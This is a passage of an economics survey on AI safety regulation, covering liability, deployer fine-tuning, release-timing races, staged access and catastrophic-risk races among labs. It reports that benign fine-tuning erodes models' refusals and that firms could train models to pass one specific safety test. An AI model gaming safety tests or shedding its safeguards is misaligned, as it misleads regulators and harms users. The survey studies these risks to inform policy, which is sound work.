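Five deployers spend too much on safety when judged by market welfare, which leaves out harm to consumers that firms do not pay for. An extension of the model includes this harm. With *g* at 0.8, the five deployers spend too little once the uncompensated, preventable harm exceeds about 22% of what the same accidents cost them. If the two amounts are equal, the best level is about 100, compared with the deployers' target of 80, so a floor of 100 would be about right even though it looks wasteful on market welfare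 alone. Harm to people who are not customers would change the result in the same way if it grew with sales.

The share of harm that firms pay for depends on the law. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI developers as manufacturers, so victims can hold more firms liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) casts doubt on liability rules in general, noting that it is hard to hold developers liable under them and that contracts divide losses between developer and deployer without covering the person harmed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that deployers will check AI systems too little if they bear only a fraction of the social cost of failures. In Tsoy's formula, a deployer that pays a quarter of the preventable cost aims for half as much safety training as one that pays all of it.

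Tsoy also assumes that the developer's safety training survives whatever deployers do next. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeTune* by fine-tuning four small open-weight models on harmless data, such as mathematics, code and medical questions, and measuring how often each model refused harmful requests before and afterwards. Refusals fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on mathematics made little difference, but one Llama model trained on code went from refusing 78% of harmful requests to 14%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found a similarly large loss of safety in a medical version of another Llama model, whose score for unsafe answers rose from 1.6 to 61.2, although the score of a different medical version rose only to 4.8.

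This is consistent with the claim that deployers have a reason to invest, because further training brought the Llama code model's refusals back up to 99%. But a deployer has to notice the damage first. When Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, refusals fell by only four points on general tests. On tests written for fair lending, the share of answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. A deployer running only the general tests would probably have released the model.

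The same experiments cast doubt on Tsoy's assumption that every rule is perfectly enforced. One medical model refused about 80% of harmful requests on one standard test and 22% on another. A regulator that required a refusal rate of at least 50% would pass or fail the model depending on which test it used. Deployers would also have an incentive to train for that test alone.

Real deployers differ in size and skill, but the main version of the model treats them as identical. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. In Tsoy's extension to unequal firms, a deployer's incentive to invest in safety is proportional to its sales. When β is 1, a deployer with a quarter of the market leader's sales therefore aims for half as much safety training, even if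 each accident is just as costly. A safety floor would mostly bind these small deployers, which are also the most likely to give up AI because of it.

The assumption of a single developer is unrealistic. Akimitsu found usage spread over a dozen providers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 providers and traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations, many of which combine models, data and computing from several suppliers. Tsoy argues that if deployers find it costly to switch, competition among developers would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged. This seems too strong. A developer's return on safety training grows with the number of deployers it serves, so dividing deployers among several developers should reduce what each developer invests. Tsoy does expect safety to be generally lower where deployers use open-weight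 models, because they lose the benefit of a commercial developer's additional training.

The results cover modest harms and modest advantages from AI. They do not apply to catastrophes, whose risk all firms may share. They also may not hold where AI lets one deployer drive others out of business. A firm might then invest just enough to eliminate a rival, and a firm about to leave the market would invest nothing.

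### Competition on price and competition on quality

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) finds that competition policies that help buyers compare prices have different effects from those that help them compare quality. The paper considers one developer and two deployers, such as rival makers of legal assistants. The developer sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for using the finished model. Each deployer then decides how much of its own data to use for fine-tuning, which improves the product, and sets its price to customers. Quality here is mainly reliability, and the paper assumes that buyers can see it.

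Stronger quality competition always benefits consumers in this model, because deployers fine-tune on more data to keep their customers. Stronger price competition lowers prices, but it also lowers the profit from each customer whom better quality would attract, so deployers use less data. The developer partly offsets this effect by cutting its fine-tuning price. Stronger price competition therefore benefits consumers only if the costs of computing and preparing the data are high enough. If those costs are low, deployers already fine-tune a lot, and consumers lose more from the decline in fine-tuning than they gain from lower prices.

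The following example gives the solutions to the model's equations before and after the strength of price competition doubles. "Cost" is the computing-cost coefficient plus twice the data-preparation coefficient. Consumer surplus is what buyers gain beyond the price they pay.

| Cost | Price | Data used by each deployer | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1.1) | 0.93 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.37 |
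| High (4) | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.087 → 0.083 | 0.12 → 0.15 |

In the paper's example, price competition lowers prices whether computing costs are low or high, but it leaves consumers about 8% worse off when costs are low and 18% better off when they are high. Some passages in the paper's policy discussion reverse this condition, though its formal results agree with the example. Since computing costs are falling, Qian and colleagues expect price competition to help consumers less over time. Computing subsidies, by contrast, repay their cost only when computing costs are low and the subsidy rate is moderate.

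Quality competition among deployers always raises the developer's profit and lowers the deployers', so deployers have reason to resist policies that promote it. Price competition can raise deployers' profits, because the developer may reduce what it charges them by more than they lose from lower prices.

Both models imply that pressure on prices can weaken the incentive to invest. Tsoy's deployers invest because accidents cost them money, whether or not customers can judge safety in advance, while firms in Qian and colleagues' model invest because buyers reward visible quality. Regulators can strengthen that reward by acting against false advertising, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in its case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". Liability or a minimum standard is better suited to hidden faults and harm to outsiders.

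Both models also assume that deployers can train the developer's model further, and some are losing that option. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Deployers can still write detailed instructions for a model, filter its output or fine-tune an open-weight model instead. But if they stay with a closed model that they cannot retrain, more of the safety work falls to the developer, who receives only part of the benefit in Tsoy's model.

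## When rivalry makes developers release too early, and when too late

Developers choose both how much to spend on making a model safe and when to release it. Waiting gives a developer more time for testing, but it loses sales and a rival may release first. Choi and colleagues analyze this choice for one developer and then for two rivals, and compare the results to isolate the effect of competition. Rivals may release too early or too late, depending mainly on how good their tests are, how similar their models are and how much of the market the first to release keeps.

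### A single developer and its liability

The calculation has two periods, which count equally in these examples. A new AI model is unsafe with probability *p*. If it is safe, then in each period of sales the developer earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain a further *C*. If it is unsafe, it causes harm *D* in its first period on the market, and the developer pays *L* of this in liability. *C*, *D* and *L* are expressed as multiples of one period's profit.

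A developer that releases at once finds out for certain whether the model is safe, and can withdraw it before the second period if it is not. Its expected profit is 2(1 − p) − pL. A developer that waits spends the first period testing. The tests catch an unsafe model with probability *t* and never raise a false alarm, so waiting yields (1 − p) − p(1 − t)L. Provided the developer expects a profit at all, immediate release is better when

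1 − p > ptL.

On the left is the extra period of profit from a safe model, and on the right is the liability that testing would avoid. Society makes the same comparison with the full benefits and harms, and prefers immediate release when (1 − p)(1 + C) > ptD. The two conditions coincide if

L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose that consumers gain four times the developer's profit (C = 4) and an unsafe model does harm worth ten times that profit (D = 10). The right liability is then D/(1 + C) = 10/5, or twice the profit. If tests catch 80% of unsafe models, both the developer and society favour immediate release when *p*, the probability that the model is unsafe, is below 38%, testing first when it is between 38% and 71%, and no release above that. A developer liable for all the harm would start testing at 11% and decide against release at 33%. It would be too cautious because it would pay for all the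 harm but receive only a fifth of the benefit.

In this example, tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe models never change the developer's decision. The developer learns more from releasing the model than from testing it, and earns money while it learns, so it either releases at once or not at all.

### Two rivals with perfect tests

Two identical developers now compete. If both release at the same time, they split the market and each bears half the usual liability. If only one releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other arrives. The correlation *c* between the two models' risks runs from 0, where the safety of one is unrelated to the safety of the other, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe.

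Suppose first that tests always detect danger. Early release then teaches the developers nothing that they could not learn by testing, and it changes their combined profit by

E = (1 − p) − pL.

If *E* is negative, they would do best together by waiting. But a developer also gains by getting in before its rival. With both periods counting equally, this gain is

G = (1 − p)(1 − p + cp)(k − 0.5).

The product of the first two factors is the chance that both models are safe, and the last factor is the first mover's extra market share. If its rival waits, a developer gains E + G by releasing early. If the rival also releases early, the developer gains E/2 + G by doing the same, since the two split the first-period loss.

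With p = 0.55, L = 1 and c = 0.8, *E* is −0.10. The table shows one developer's expected profit in each situation.

| First mover's share *k* | *G* | Both wait | Both release early | It alone releases early | Its rival alone releases early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

At k = 0.8, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush, and each earns a fifth less than if both had waited. At k = 0.6, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does. At k = 0.7, each does better by matching its rival, so both waiting and both rushing are stable outcomes. If a developer expects its rival to rush, it can earn 0.20 by rushing too, but only 0.17 by waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out.

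That middle case assumes that two developers who split the market also split the liability. This is reasonable for bad advice, where harm grows with the number of users, but doubtful for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. If each developer faced the full liability even with few customers, releasing early alongside a rival would be far more costly. At k = 0.8, one developer would then release early while the other waited.

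### Why similar models make a race likelier

If the rival's model turns out to be unsafe, the rival leaves and the other developer gets the whole market, whether or not it released first. Being first therefore helps only if both models are safe, which is more likely when the models are similar. At *k* = 0.8 and *c* = 0, the chance that both are safe is 20% and *G* is 0.06, so it is stable for both developers to rush and also for both to wait. At *c* = 0.8, the chance is 40% and *G* is 0.12. Once *c* passes about 0.53, the only stable outcome is for both to rush, even though neither model is more dangerous than before.

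When tests are imperfect, similarity between models also widens the gap between each developer's own interests and the pair's joint interests. Developers learn about only one risk from two early releases of near-identical models, rather than the two separate risks they would learn about if the models were unrelated. Early release is then worth less to the pair, but each developer still wants to be first.

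Price competition can add to the problem. Choi and colleagues extend the analysis to let rivalry reduce the profit on each customer. They find that where races already occur, a small reduction in this profit makes them occur under more conditions, because it weakens the developers' joint reason to release early more than it weakens each developer's incentive to release first.

### When each developer waits for the other

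Weak tests can instead make developers release too late. Suppose two models are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe (c = 1). If one developer releases first, the other learns for free whether its own model is safe. Take p = 0.6, L = 1, k = 0.6 and tests that catch three out of four unsafe models. Each developer expects a profit of 0.10 if both release at once, but only 0.07 if both wait, because the tests sometimes miss an unsafe model.

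A developer that waits while its rival releases has an expected payoff of 0.16, because it enters only if the rival's model proves safe. Releasing first while the rival waits yields only 0.04. Each developer prefers to wait and free-ride on a release by its rival, whatever the rival does, so neither releases in the first period.

In this example, a larger first-mover advantage would remove the conflict between individual and joint profit. Once *k* exceeds 0.75, both developers release early, which maximizes their joint profit. Tests that caught more than about 82% of unsafe models would also remove the conflict, because waiting would then be best for the pair as well as for each developer. Free-riding can occur even between unrelated models, when a developer delays release in the hope that its rival's model will fail and leave the market to it.

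The delay is too long only when judged by the developers' joint profit, which leaves out most of the harm. In the example, early release harms the public 60% of the time. Waiting cuts this to 26%, the chance that the models are unsafe and at least one developer's test misses it. If *C* = 4, society gains from early release only when *D* is below about 5.9. If *D* = 10, the developers' free-riding on each other protects the public, and a regulator who pushed them to release sooner would make things worse.

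For L = 1, Choi and colleagues also show which failure can occur at each level of danger, excluding races that depend on the fear of missing out. With k = 0.8, a race is possible when *p* is between 50% and about 62%, and excessive waiting is possible between about 62% and 73%. Above 73% the developers wait with or without competition, as they should. Better tests do not steadily reduce either failure. If tests are very poor, early release may be best for both developers and there is no conflict. Somewhat better tests make joint waiting worthwhile before they remove the temptation to rush, so they can create a race.

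### What the policy advice achieves

Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability by the single-developer formula and then reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between models. Where that is impractical, they see a case for direct rules on release. They derive this advice for situations where the harm is so large that society would want neither developer to release in the first period.

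The cutoffs in the next table separate the effect of liability from that of competition. They assume perfect tests, *k* = *c* = 0.8, C = 4 and D = 10.

| Who decides | Liability | Early release when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Society | | 33% |
| One developer | 1 | 50% |
| Two rivals | 1 | 56%, possibly 60% |
| One developer | 2 | 33% |
| Two rivals | 2 | 39%, possibly 44% |

With liability at 1, a single developer already releases too early at risks between 33% and 50%, when waiting would be better for society. Competition extends that range only to 56%, or to 60% if fear of missing out takes hold. Merging the two developers would therefore remove about a quarter of the range, or almost two fifths if that fear takes hold. Raising liability to 2 would remove about three quarters of the range, or three fifths with that fear, even if both developers kept competing. In a market where developers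 pay for little of the harm they cause, people may blame competition for releases that a monopolist would also have made.

A regulator could also offset the rivalry by raising liability above the level the formula gives. With liability at about 2.6, the certain race would stop at the 33% cutoff, though a race driven by fear of missing out would remain possible up to 38%. The regulator would then have to estimate how strong the first-mover advantage is and how similar the models are, as well as *C* and *D*.

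Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first-mover advantage through public support for open-source and open-weight models, which give customers a cheaper alternative to the leader. The market shares discussed earlier suggest that the advantage may already be small among business customers. An article in Lawfare argues that AI products in general have few of the network effects that would lock in a first mover, and that rivals soon copy what a leader discovers. But copying also makes models more alike, which encourages developers to wait for one another when tests are weak.

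Open weights are another difficulty for the theory, because Choi and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model after one period. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Public support for open weights might weaken the race but also make each mistaken release more harmful.

Regulators have few ways to reduce similarity directly. Choi and colleagues propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data, in the hope that they will develop different methods. A safety rule could increase similarity if it led every developer to rely on the same test, because their models might then share any faults the test misses.

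How much enforcement a direct rule on release needs depends on the market. At k = 0.7 in the first example, neither developer wants to rush if it is sure the other will wait, so a credible common release date would need little enforcement. At k = 0.8, each gains by releasing before that date, so the rule needs inspections and penalties. Even a well-enforced national rule may fail to stop a race with foreign developers, and Choi and colleagues point to cooperation between the United States and China as a possible answer.

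### When a delay is worth its cost

A rule that delays release is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree mainly about how that learning happens.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If people start out believing there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive, their estimate falls to 27% after ten years without one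 and 12% after twenty. The best policy starts adoption in the least dangerous sectors and typically expands it slowly at first and faster later.

Faster technical progress can justify slower adoption. Suppose AI would raise a sector's annual output from 1 to 1.5, but after a disaster it would do damage worth twice what it produced. The chance of disaster is 1% a year, and half of the adopting sectors would be unable to stop using the technology. Future output is discounted at 5% a year, and the old technology improves by 1% a year. If AI improves by 2% a year, the expected loss from adopting now is about 0.38, less than the immediate gain of 0.5, so the sector should adopt. If AI improves by 4% a year, the expected loss is about 0.88, so the sector should wait. The more capable technology would do more damage after a disaster, and its benefits last so far into the future that a short delay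 would sacrifice little in comparison.

Firms in this economy adopt AI too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the sectors where AI is most profitable are not necessarily those where it is safest. Setting a separate tax for each sector can correct both errors. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the government cannot do this, it can still improve outcomes by banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

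In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) gets a different answer by assuming instead that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His calculation covers two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with a probability of 40%, damage of 3. Adopting now loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If the harm appears, society can stop, and if it does not, society gets the benefit again. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 on average, which brings the total to 0.4, compared with zero for never adopting.

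Now suppose laboratory tests could find the harm without any adoption. Waiting would yield 0.6 if the tests were perfect, and it would beat immediate adoption as long as they caught more than 75% of harmful systems. The single developer above made the same comparison, with a liability of 2. The case for a pause therefore depends on how good pre-release tests are or could become during the pause.

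The answer also changes if society cannot reverse adoption. With a 40% chance of harm, it should then not adopt at all in the first period. At 30%, it should adopt by about 58%, enough to learn something while limiting the damage it would have to live with. (The solutions printed in the January 2024 draft do not quite match its own payoffs, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

These positions conflict less than the titles suggest, because they apply to different harms. A laboratory can test whether a model gives instructions for making a toxin, but it can't easily discover how several years of relying on AI will affect schoolchildren. Use would reveal that harm, but Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of where adoption may be irreversible, so limited adoption is the natural compromise. A harm that could end every developer's business needs separate analysis, because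 no developer could withdraw the model and carry on afterwards.

### Releasing in stages

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe a rule for limiting adoption. When the risk is uncertain, the regulator caps the number of users in the first period, then approves a full release or orders a withdrawal based on the trial's results. When the expected harm is low enough, the developer may release to everyone from the start.

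Developers in this analysis sometimes run such trials voluntarily, but they admit too many users because they ignore most of the harm to others. In one version of the analysis, the best trial size grows with the square of the ratio between the value of the information and the cost of obtaining it. A regulator who estimates that ratio at half the developer's figure would allow a trial a quarter as large. The gap widens if users overlook harm to themselves, since they then pay more than the product is worth to them.

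Liability could in principle produce the same result as the cap, but only if developers and the regulator agree about the risk. In the single-developer example with perfect tests and L = 2, suppose the regulator believes a model has a 40% chance of being unsafe and the developer believes 15%. The developer expects to gain 0.85 from early release and pay 0.30 in damages, so it releases early. Deterring it would take a liability of almost 6. With liability that high, a more pessimistic developer would forgo early release at any risk above 15%, although early release benefits society at risks up to 33%.

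The regulator cannot tailor the penalty to each developer's beliefs, because it does not know them and developers would misreport them to pay less. A developer also cannot pay more than it has, so even an accurate penalty is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms. A cap on users works without knowledge of developers' beliefs, but it depends on the regulator's own estimate of the risk, which Guerreiro and colleagues also use to measure social welfare. In their analysis, an overcautious regulator that blocked useful products would therefore appear to be acting correctly.

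Staged approval has precedents. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their analysis, a trial loses its purpose if a release is irreversible, and the regulator should then permit models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

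The analysis considers only one developer. With two, the order of approval would decide who gets the first-mover advantage. If the regulator took six months longer to review one application, the other applicant could win the market. Publishing the first developer's trial results would help the second avoid the same faults, but it would also give each developer a reason to let the other go first.

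A staged release can also favour particular users. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies models that help people find security flaws. Defenders have to build and test a repair, while attackers need only exploit the flaw, so equal access to a better model speeds up attackers more. Giving defenders the model first offsets this, and doing so was the developer's own best choice in 80–95% of the simulations. The simulations' inputs came from a structured survey of language models, so the results are weak evidence of how often real developers would make that choice, but the reason for favouring defenders does not depend on those estimates.

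In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how liability should change when defenders get early access to a model. A bank, for example, has to search its software for flaws and repair them, while an attacker needs to find only one. Greater liability makes the bank search harder, but an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. Partial liability may therefore be best when the head start is short. A longer head start lets the bank repair more before the attacker gets access, which supports greater liability, or even full liability if the head start is long enough. But it also makes everyone else wait longer for the model, and if they lose a lot by waiting, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better.

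## How the number of competing labs affects a risk they all share

A developer's own caution is not enough to protect it from a catastrophe that would end every developer's business.

Suppose three labs each expect future profits worth 100. One lab can take profits worth 2 from the others by working faster, but this adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that ruins all three. The lab speeds up because it gains 2 and its own expected loss is only 1, although the added risk lowers the three labs' combined expected profits by 3. If all three speed up, none gets ahead and each is 3 worse off. People outside the industry would lose far more, and no lab counts those losses.

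Adding labs can increase the risk they share, because each lab then owns a smaller part of what a catastrophe would destroy and has more rivals to take profits from. But it can also weaken the motive to hurry, because a small lead is less likely to determine the winner when there are many labs. Formal models produce different results depending on which of these effects they include.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

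Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. At *e* = 1, a team is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster.

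Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and are equally likely to win. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Gain and loss balance at

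s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Safety falls as teams are added, because each team is less likely to be the one that bears the consequences of its own shortcuts.

The table gives the probability of disaster in two cases, using the paper's formulas. In the first, the teams are bitter rivals and shortcuts matter a lot. In the second, they are less hostile and capability matters more.

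| Case | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Information raises the risk in these cases because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety would benefit them. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. A weak team seldom wins against four others, so when teams know only their own capabilities, the risk falls from 3% to 1% as the number of teams rises from two to five.

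*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) showed that the finding about information depends on how decisive a small lead is. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, while Emery-Xu and colleagues let chance affect the result of a race between two states. In their model, rivals compete less when public information shows that they are far apart, and take fewer precautions when it shows that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise it is usually safer for both sides to know how far apart they are. The race also becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each side then relies on the other's precautions.

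### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Labs competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks, must divide limited resources between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how they do this. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts some from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

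In the model, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI, even after allowing for the danger, as long as the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the university where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

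Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that reaches it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm 5, and AGI has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe. The expected value of reaching it is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so a firm with no rivals would stop. If there are five equal firms and one leaves, the other four continue, and the firm that left still expects to lose 3.5. If it stays, its one-in-five chance of winning reduces that expected loss to 2.9. All five therefore race, although each would be better off if they all stopped.

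In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe, presumably because firms that expect to gain from AGI have something to protect. Above that size, it makes catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few labs. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

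*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds conditions under which firms race at an expected loss, using a different method based on the value of being able to delay an investment. It calls these conditions the "suicide region". It concludes that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential. Such liability would have to cost a lab something before the catastrophe, since nobody could collect damages afterwards.

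### Why two rivals may be worse than five

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It assumes that safety costs no money but makes a technology weaker. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and a catastrophe follows if the least careful player crosses an unknown threshold.

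If all *N* players are level, a player that slightly loosens its safety standards improves its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N². This is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The temptation to loosen is greatest with two because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players. By Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of players if even the one that most wants to win values winning less than avoiding the catastrophe. A single developer would be safer than any group of rivals.

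All players end up equally reckless in this model. The danger depends entirely on the least careful player, so any player that is more careful only reduces its own chance of winning. How careful the group can be therefore depends on the player that most wants to win.

### How much a common rule would slow the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the problem with a model of a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger at every later stage.

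Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab, to maximize their joint profit, would keep adding delay until *V* fell to *r*, the monthly discount rate. A lab deciding alone stops adding delay much earlier, when *V* falls to

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

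The first term is *N* times *r* because each of the *N* labs counts only one *N*th of the danger it adds. The second comes from the contest for commercial leadership, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end of the period. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With these values, three racing labs would accept a month of delay only if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

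| Arrangement | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

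These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and sets κ to produce that result. The model then calculates how the outcome changes under other arrangements.

The 69-month figure also rests on the strong assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. This is why the takeoff takes less than four times as long even though the common rule almost ends capability research. By the end, the labs would have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start. If chip supplies grew more slowly, research at the same share would take much longer.

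The comparison also depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs choose the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are not specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

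Gan separates the effect of the contest from that of the danger each lab imposes on the others. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to take into account all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because each effect strengthens the other. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% in the scenario where the risk starts at 25%.

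The rows for different numbers of labs assume that an extra lab does not increase the total danger at a given speed. If each lab adds its own danger, adding labs can make each one slow down. But the total risk rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

### Restraint by one lab, audits and open research

If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three. Rivals may instead respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution.

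Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies agreed in September 2026 to adopt safety controls and audits. The Accord lets each lab choose its own speed, so labs gain as much from racing as before. If audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, it would be 4%.

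A fall of 21 points is still large, so the model gives no reason to dismiss audits. It also leaves out how well auditors do their work. If an auditor could block a training run, the auditor would also limit speed, and the conclusion would no longer hold.

Open research would slow the race without a rule on speed, provided every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, because each lab's research would advance all of them together. Each lab would weigh the whole danger of its research against the benefit of earlier arrival, and would choose the same pace that a common rule would set. Gan notes that in practice labs publish after delays and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model defines the danger as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the risk that published findings could help criminals and terrorists.

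### When rivals can hold each other back

The labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it. Real labs can watch their rivals and respond, which may let them restrain each other without a law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up. The heads of rival labs soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-maximizing labs would slow down voluntarily.

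Each lab can speed up, pause and resume at any time. Safety work advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the labs' top speed, and there is danger only while the more advanced lab is ahead of it. A lab's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two thresholds,

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Suppose a year of top-speed progress raises a lab's own profits by 40% and cuts its rival's by 30%, and safety work advances at half the top speed. If both labs race instead of pacing, their profits grow 5 percentage points faster each year, so both prefer to race if the hazard is below 5% a year. A lab that slows down alone gives up 20 percentage points of growth a year, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 20%. Between these thresholds, each lab will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it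 expects the other to race.

Faster safety work makes restraint easier. If safety work advanced at 80% of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 8%. But even when the hazard is above both thresholds, a leading lab that is already far ahead of safety work may prefer to keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a lab's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them, the lab can break away and build a lead before its rival responds. With a hazard of 6% a year and a discount rate of 15%, the labs in the example can sustain pacing only if the secrecy lasts no more than about eight months. At a hazard of 10%, the limit rises to about 40 months. Below 5%, they cannot sustain pacing even with immediate disclosure. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this period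 of secrecy.

A permanent pause raises a different problem, because each lab wants the other to stop first. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two labs that cannot restart once they stop, where the danger continues until both have stopped.

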